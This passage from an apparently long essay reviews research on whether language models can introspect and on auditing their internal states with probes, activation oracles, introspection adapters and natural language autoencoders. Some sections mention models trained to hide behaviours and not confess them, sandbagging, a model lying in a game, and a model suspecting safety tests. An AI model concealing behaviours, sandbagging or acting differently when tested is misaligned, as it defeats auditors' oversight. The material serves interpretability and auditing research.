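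Lindsey's third condition, internality, excludes such cases because the report can't depend on the model's own earlier text. The fourth and last condition, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. This is harder to test, and the experiments provide only indirect evidence of it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model's activations so that it tends to output "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The answer is accurate, and the state caused it by an internal route, but the model may not have represented anything about itself beforehand. An auditor who only wants to know which concept is active could perhaps do without this condition.

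### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's main experiment is concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", the researcher records the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for other words. In a different prompt, the researcher tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model responds, the researcher adds a multiple of the "bread" vector to its activations at one layer.

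A second language model graded the answers, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can work out from its own words that a concept was injected. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

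Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often produced garbled text.

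To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected them while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't increase. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this gave it an excuse to mention the concept. When the prompt let it discuss a concept of its choice even after answering "no", the detection rate was still 18%. However, the model needed to know about the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

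These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose, for simplicity, that the model answers "yes" only in the 20% of trials it gets completely right. With no false alarms in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The two likelihood ratios are then

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{none})} > \frac{0.20}{0.03}\approx 7, \qquad \frac{P(\text{no}\mid\text{injection})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{none})}\approx\frac{0.80}{1}=0.8$$

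A "no" should therefore hardly change anyone's mind.

The researcher avoids circularity here because she knows what she did to the activations without relying on a probe or the model. Similarly, a child watching the Sally-Anne test knows where Sally believes the marble is because the child saw her hide it.

The experimenter knows whether she injected a vector with more certainty than she knows what it meant. She made the "bread" vector by subtracting one average activation from another, a method also used to find truth directions, and Lindsey warns that such vectors may carry other meanings for the model. If the model reports "baking", the report may be wrong, or the vector may have represented baking.

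The experiment also provides little evidence about states that nobody has disturbed. Models never encounter injections in training, and a model may detect an injected concept because it doesn't belong there, even if it can't detect its ordinary states. The injected concepts were also mostly single words, such as "bread", which are neither true nor false. Lindsey leaves open whether the method could extend to whole propositions, so we don't know whether a model would detect a change in how it represents "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

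Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. The researcher forces the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether it meant to. The model usually answers that the word was an accident. If the researcher also injects the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, the model more often says it intended the word. Injecting the vector after the reply doesn't have this effect. The answer therefore depends on the model's earlier activations, as a grounded report should. But the model also makes up a reason why bread came to mind, so an answer can be partly grounded and partly invented.

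### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on large open-weight models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things. This unreliability seriously limits the use of self-reports for finding out what a model represents.

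It is also unclear what the models are detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added "gaslight" trials, which used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left the activations unaltered. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

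One argument is that even perfect detection wouldn't establish introspection in a strong sense. A system could use a simple rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever its activation values exceeded some threshold. It would respond to the state without representing it as a state of its own.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. It argues that detecting a change with an internal cause is access to an internal state, provided the report is grounded and doesn't merely translate the change into a word. For checking a model's states, whether this counts as introspection matters less than what the report measures. Even if a report reliably indicates that something is unusual, an auditor can't use that to tell whether the model represents Canberra as the capital.

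### The route from a state to a report

The same study traces how an injection leads to a report. Its prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier output to learn from and nobody has to judge free text. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These figures reflect favourable conditions, since the researchers chose the best-performing layer, strength and 300 concepts beforehand.

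Two groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, affect the model's reports. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models usually reported that token's position. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models reported fewer positions, even if the router heads still carried the location. So a late layer can contain the information without it reaching the answer.

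*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes a two-stage process, in which early features that carry evidence of an injection suppress later ones that produce the default "no". Macar, one of its lead researchers, reports that models lack the ability to detect injections after their initial training on text, and gain it when developers train them further to act as assistants. Explicit training can greatly improve this ability. The paper cites work by Rivera and Africa in which briefly retrained models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and identified 71.2%, with no false alarms.

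In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no ability to detect changes to their own computation in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered activations, attention heads or other internal features while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. These runs were compared with sham runs, in which nothing was altered. The score is an AUROC, here the chance that the model's "yes" is stronger in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting as half. A model that always answers "yes" detects every alteration but scores only 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. In the main set of 11,216 paired trials, the models together scored about 0.5007.

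The information was nevertheless present in the activations of two of the models, where a linear probe detected with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy whether Ferrara had intervened. A model trained to report such interventions correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the method could detect accurate self-reports. One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial but expressed less confidence after an intervention, and its confidence alone scored 0.647 for detecting interventions.

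Ferrara's null result may not conflict with the success on the ten-token task. In that task, the concepts were hand-picked and the models were told exactly where to look, while Ferrara asked about changes during unrelated work. Small models may have a weak ability that appears only under favourable conditions.

Another explanation for missing reports is that a model can put only some of its states into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with the Jacobian lens, the tool that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false". The lens averages an activation's causal effect on later output across many contexts, as *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the lens picks out form a privileged set that the model can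 use in reports and deliberate reasoning, while it cannot access most of its own processing.

If they are right, even an honest model could fail to report a state because it lies outside this set. The model might not report a state inside the set well either. In Lindsey's "love" example, the model is ready to output the word but may have no representation of its own state.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

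Other researchers test, without using activations, whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a typical question is what the second character of the model's response to a given prompt would be. The researchers can check the answer by running the prompt separately. They trained Llama 70B to answer such questions about itself and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap.

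Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by retraining it on answers from another company's model, without telling it what had changed. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suspect that the model simulates its response and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why models couldn't predict, for example, the main character's name in a story they would write, since a whole story is too long to simulate before answering. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

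Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, because it concerns what a model would do rather than its current state. It is also of limited use to an auditor, who can run the prompt and see what the model does.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that such an advantage may not come from introspection at all. Similar models are good at predicting each other, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would explain, using 21 open models. They measured a model's knowledge of grammar directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They also asked it which sentence was better. Writing $D$ for the direct preference and $M$ for the preference in the model's answers, they compared

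$$r(M_A, D_A) \quad\text{with}\quad r(M_A, D_B)$$

where $r$ is the correlation across sentence pairs and $B$ is another model. In the closest comparisons, $A$ and $B$ differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

If model $A$ had special access to its own knowledge, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Asking a model and comparing its probabilities both gave mostly correct judgements of grammar, but the two methods agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). So a model's answer about a sentence can be correct without being a readout of the knowledge the model uses to write. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, but Song and colleagues didn't, so such training may still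 create some access.

Singh and colleagues found a further problem in experiments that ask models to report labels computed from their own activations. In one of these experiments, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads a text claiming that the capital is Rome. The researchers use the activations to measure how strongly the model represents each answer, sort the results into three groups, and ask the model to predict the group after seeing some examples. They take success as a sign that models can introspect on their beliefs.

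Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the same groups from the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". No layer has processed the embeddings yet, so they can't contain the outcome of a conflict between beliefs.

| Model | Belief measured | Model's own reports | Probe on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | the learned fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | the false claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
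| Gemma 3 27B | the learned fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | the false claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The probes did as well as the models or better, so success on this task doesn't require access to the model's own states. This doesn't prove that the models lack such access. The probes also had the advantage of learning from up to 450 examples, while the models saw 30.

In a related experiment on sentences about right and wrong actions, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe that defined the state to be reported. The resulting direction in the activations was unrelated to what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label, so they had probably been relying on the sentences' meaning. But this test is demanding, because a model may not use an arbitrary direction and so may never have learned to report it.

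### Comparing reports with the process behind a choice

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested grounding by giving models preferences they couldn't guess from common sense. They trained models to choose on behalf of invented customers, such as "Gregor Samsa", who wants a washing machine and cares about noise, price and three other attributes to randomly chosen degrees. The training data included only the customers' choices. Afterwards, the researchers worked out the models' preferences from new choices and separately asked them how much weight each attribute had.

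Accurate reports took much longer to appear than good choices. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new customer's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38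 in both groups, while contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others. This suggests that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce reports to use it. An experiment on a smaller model supports this: its reports improved when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

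This test doesn't need a probe to identify the preference or a judgement about whether the report is true, but the result is still early. Atkinson and colleagues built all 32 accurate reporters on one version of the larger model and all 32 inaccurate ones on another, so part of the difference in similarity may come from differences between those versions. The test also concerns preferences that the researchers had instilled, and a preference about washing machines may not work like a belief about Australia.

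### When asking changes the reading

Researchers usually need a probe to check reports about states that nobody has planted. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes for four emotional or mental states, including happiness and interest, in eight models. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was, for example, and removed the question before the conversation continued. They took probe readings over the reply before the question and again just before the model answered.

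The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive association, those readings explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while readings taken after the question explained 13.6%. The question moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after the user's ordinary next message. A rating may therefore describe a state that exists only because someone asked. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction usually moved the rating the expected way, which suggests some causal connection. But the rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

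The question may not have changed the model's happiness, or whatever corresponds to it, because a question about the length of the last reply moved the happiness reading just as far. Either any request for a number disturbs the state, or the probe reads differently in that context, as the truth probes of Schouten and colleagues did after irrelevant text.

The difficulty is that the probe serves as the standard here, so the reports' score inherits its errors. If the errors of the report and the probe are unrelated, their correlation is, in the simplest case,

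$$r(\text{report},\text{probe}) = r(\text{report},\text{state}) \times r(\text{state},\text{probe})$$

Suppose a self-report has a correlation of 0.5 with the internal state, a probe has a correlation of 0.6 with it, and their errors are uncorrelated. The correlation between the self-report and the probe is then only 0.3, so the self-report looks less accurate than it is. Even a perfect self-report would have a correlation of only 0.6 with this probe.

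Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes without using the ratings. They pushed the activations in opposite directions along each probe and asked another language model which of the two replies sounded, for example, happier. Its median accuracy was 82%. The probe readings were also higher when they told the model to answer as happily as possible. These checks show that the probes are related to how the model writes, but a model can write cheerfully on instruction whatever state it is in. Errors in the self-report and the probe may also be correlated. If both followed the tone of the conversation, they would agree well even if neither tracked the model's state.

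## Models trained to describe activations in words

A linear probe measures one property, which the researcher has to choose before training it. To learn both how happy a model is and whether it represents Canberra as Australia's capital, she needs two probes, and neither will reveal a state she hasn't thought of. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in English.

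### Asking questions about activations

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe LatentQA's training data as synthetic conversations in which an instruction gives the model some trait, such as talking like a pirate. A second language model receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the instruction supplies the right answer. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model.

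Karvonen and colleagues extended the method to activation oracles, which should answer any question about activations. To question one, a researcher runs the target model on a text and records activations at one layer. Her prompt for the oracle contains a question and one placeholder token per activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

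$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The program rescales the recorded activation to the length of the activation it will be added to. For example, if the recorded activation has length 200 and the other has length 50, the program scales the recorded one down to 50 before adding it.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Typical question | Source of the answer |
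|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | the instruction in the conversation |
| Classification | Is this statement true? | labels in existing datasets |
| Nearby text | Which tokens came just before this? | the text itself |

All these answers concern the text that the target model read, not how the model interpreted it. An oracle could score perfectly by recovering the text from the activations and answering the questions itself. A linear probe is too simple to do this, but an oracle could because it is a full language model. An oracle that worked this way would report its own judgment of whether a statement is true instead of the target model's.

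The tests were more informative because the text didn't contain the answers. In one, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word they had been trained never to say. The oracle came from a copy of the model without that training, so it had never learned the words. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals, so it probably got some of the words from the activations. However, someone who didn't already know the words couldn't have told which answers were right.

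Oracles also invent explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained simpler oracles on Pan and colleagues' data. Rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by as much as 10%. Given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

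### Adapters that make a model report its training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to report on itself instead of passing its activations to another model. They attach an introspection adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, to the model. A researcher then asks the model an ordinary question, such as whether it has any unusual habits, and it should describe what it learned in training.

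Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B and installed a known behaviour in each, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter across many of these variants to make each describe its own behaviour, using descriptions of the installed behaviours as the training answers. In a second stage, another language model rated the reports for accuracy, and training favoured those with high ratings.

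They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model using the adapter and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

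These scores depend on the judges. If the judges in training and testing both accepted vague descriptions, the adapter would learn to write vague descriptions and still score well.

The adapter also raises many false alarms, often reporting behaviours from its training data that the model doesn't have. In one test, it reported some form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 33.0% of responses from two models that sandbagged and 15.8% of responses from models that didn't. The likelihood ratio is 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1, so one such report would roughly double the odds that a similar model was sandbagging.

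*By Construction*, a Continuity Project blog post written in the voice of an AI model, objects that auditors care most about behaviours nobody installed. The adapter may have learned to describe whatever a model has picked up, or only the kinds of behaviour that researchers know how to install, and its training can't show which.

Shenoy and colleagues partly answer this objection by training another adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model then described the behaviour in 8% to 10% of responses, compared with none before. This is closer to an auditor's situation, but researchers had installed that behaviour too, and could not have calculated a success rate otherwise.

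### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Oracles and adapters need training answers, which researchers have only for things they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoid this with natural language autoencoders. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ close to the original $h$, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

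$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't require a description to be readable or true. They therefore start by training both parts on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During later training, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

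*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstruction score rewards a description for picking out the right activation, not for explaining what it does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. The second claim could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording didn't move the rebuilt activation further from the original.

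A false claim about a belief might lower the reconstruction score, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose that a truth direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations, with true sentences one unit above the average and false ones one unit below. If a description leaves out whether the model represents the Canberra sentence as true, the reconstructed activation is off by one unit along this direction. If the description states the opposite of what the model represents, the error is two units. Because the score squares errors, the omission lowers it by 0.001 and the reversal by 0.004. If the verbaliser reversed every such claim, the reconstructor could learn to treat "false" as meaning "true", which would remove even this small penalty. A reversed truth probe has zero loss in contrast-consistent search for much the same reason.

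*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, makes this worry more concrete with an experiment comparing two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One started from Claude's normal guesses and the other from statements Claude deliberately made false. Claude then judged how many of the verbalisers' claims were true of the text.

| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after it |
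|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though its descriptions were nearly all false. Those descriptions still contained useful clues, since they usually quoted the last token correctly and stayed vaguely on topic. Training for reconstruction also made the first autoencoder's descriptions less truthful.

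The experiment used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims about themes were true 64% of the time, but its claims about details only 24%. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small autoencoder. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. A reader can catch that error by looking at the text, but can't check a claim about the model's own processing this way.

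There is also evidence that the descriptions carry real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of an essay's writer. The model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

Interventions can test a description without relying on the reconstruction score. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model using the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

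Beliefs are harder to test in this way. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected a safety test when it hadn't said so. A language model judged which descriptions indicated this, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This shows that the grader classified the descriptions accurately, but not that Claude had the suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce mentions of testing in the descriptions, as one would expect if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, even if Claude had no belief about being tested.

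### Explaining neurons and circuits

Automated explanations of single neurons raised a similar problem earlier. A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs a single number. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model look at the texts on which a neuron was most active and suggest what they had in common. They scored each suggestion by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. As Šekrst and Geld note, this score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that usually occurs with it. The suggestion "Australian politics" might predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the word "Canberra" if the test texts are news reports and not travel guides.

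Newer systems design their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. They used GPT-5 to judge how well its explanations matched those that human researchers had published for six circuits. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that couldn't design experiments.

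The published explanations were a poor standard. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized that circuit. Some of the explanations were doubtful too. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a new test on 150 texts, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases.

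Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the agent's experimental results to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Smaller amounts made little difference, which could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

They also proposed a score that doesn't use human explanations. The agent sorts attention heads into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's output. One set of weights (KQ) determines which tokens a head attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. Haklay and colleagues swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

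$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. If $a$ is a head's average distance from its own group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Distances of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.67, and a head in the wrong group gets a negative score. For the circuit that Claude remembered, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28.

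This evaluation scores only the grouping, so an agent could sort every head correctly, describe every group wrongly and still get full marks. It also doesn't detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the experts' groups would score as well as the experts. Haklay and colleagues tested it only on attention heads and regard it as a proof of concept.

### What a describer adds to a probe

A describer can suggest explanations that nobody thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions from its autoencoder mentioned Russian well before the model replied, which led the researchers to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Researchers would probably have had no reason to train a probe for this in advance. A describer may also find information that the activations don't store linearly.

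A probe may still be better for a property that a researcher can name. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an autoencoder that Slava Chalnev developed independently. The autoencoder's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

A describer also adds far more of its own to a reading than a probe does, because it already has most of a language model's knowledge and can use it to fill in whatever an activation leaves out. This makes Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may learn the task itself more serious here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim.

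The verbaliser may already have learned the information it is meant to find in the target model's activations. In one test, the target model had a hidden aim and had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The verbaliser started as a copy of this model and sometimes named the study. It could have got the name from the activation or from its own weights, so its description was hardly independent evidence of what the activation contained.

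The oracle that found the secret words avoided this problem because it was built from a copy of the model that had never learned them. An auditor can do the same for anything a model learned in a known, late stage of training, by building the describer from a version saved before that stage. She can't do this for the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because any describer that can write useful English has probably read it too.

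## When agreement between outputs, probes and reports is evidence

Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a probe on its activations gives the same answer. This agreement doesn't confirm the answer if researchers trained the probe to predict the model's own answers, because a good probe would then match them whatever the model represented. If the model were about to answer "Sydney" to mislead someone, the probe should predict "Sydney".

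In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The probes read activations from the first part of the reasoning and predicted the final answer. The researchers also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately, and asked a second language model whether the reasoning so far had settled on an answer. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the second model couldn't identify it until later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually.

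Boppana and colleagues describe these probes as tracking the model's belief, but the probes show when the final answer becomes predictable, not that the model represents it as true. The forced answers can't show that either, because they are outputs of the same model. Knowing when the answer becomes predictable is still useful, since stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions, with similar accuracy.

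A milder form of the problem arises when the labels come from the facts, but the model answers truthfully in every training example. The correct answer and the model's output then always match, so the probe could have learned either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this using a game in which a model sometimes lies. Probes trained on its exchanges with an ally read the true value in the middle layers and gave the opposite reading only in later ones. An inverted reading doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the true value, because the probe may just be following the output. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist.

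### What agreeing witnesses prove

In Kant's courtroom, one unknown witness vouched for another. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered a better case, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts, Lewis thought their agreement could make the story very probable, because there are so many possible false stories that independent liars would hardly ever pick the same one. But he insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied that independence was enough, even if no witness had any credibility alone.

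Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that Lewis was right if we define the terms in the usual way. Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that it is true. The reports are independent if, once we know whether $A$ is true, the first tells us nothing more about the second. A report has no credibility alone if $P(A\mid E_1)=P(A)$, which means that it is equally likely whether $A$ is true or false. If both reports are like this, then

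$$P(E_1,E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid A)\,P(E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid \neg A)\,P(E_2\mid \neg A)=P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg A)$$

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agreement doesn't change the probability of $A$. If each report raises the probability a little and the two are independent, together they raise it more than either does alone.

Olsson, like Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in similar work, represents such evidence as an ordered list of reports, so ten identical reports count as ten items. How much evidence the extra items add depends on how independent they are. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each reading is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One "yes" raises the claim's probability to 0.80. The table shows what a second "yes" adds.

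| How the second reading arises | Both "yes" if the claim is true | Both "yes" if it is false | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| By copying the first half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| By always copying the first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Independently, but both readings are right only half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, if the claim is true and the first reading is "yes", the probability that the second is also "yes" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The probability that both are "yes" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The third row is Roxanne's situation with her fuel gauge.

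If both readings depend half the time on a single cue that is right 80% of the time, the figures are the same as in the second row, even though neither reading copies the other. In practice, a shared cue is the more likely problem, because few people would knowingly count one reading twice.

Huemer later decided that his proof hadn't refuted BonJour, because its conditions didn't capture what independence and lack of credibility mean. Under his revised definition, a report lacks credibility if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged whenever the other witness doesn't back it up. Agreement can then raise the probability, but this doesn't help someone whose instruments provide no evidence on their own. The probability after one report is an average of the probability if the second witness agrees and the probability if he doesn't. If agreement raises the probability and its absence leaves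 it unchanged, the average rises too, so a single report must already have been some evidence for the claim.

Agreement on a specific answer can be much stronger evidence than agreement on "yes". Two people guessing at random will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions, but will pick the same word out of 1,000 only once in a thousand tries. Suppose two sources each know a secret word 10% of the time and otherwise choose at random from 1,000 words. If they independently name the same word, it is right with a probability of about 93%, compared with about 10% for either source alone. This depends on wrong guesses being random. The models in Lederman and Mahowald's injection experiments tended to guess common, concrete things when they were wrong, so two of them might well agree on "apple" by mistake.

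### Agreement about the model and agreement about the world

A probe and a self-report can be independent evidence about a model's state without being independent evidence about the world. They may make unrelated mistakes in reading the state, but when the model is wrong about a fact, two accurate readings of its state will both be wrong about that fact.

Suppose that half the statements on some subject are true, that a model is right about 80% of the statements, and that each instrument reads the model's state correctly 90% of the time. After one "yes", the probability that the model represents the statement as true is 0.90, and the probability that the statement is true is 0.74. A second, independent "yes" raises these to 0.99 and 0.79. More readings can't raise the probability that the statement is true above 0.80, because the model is right only 80% of the time.

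### What the readings have in common

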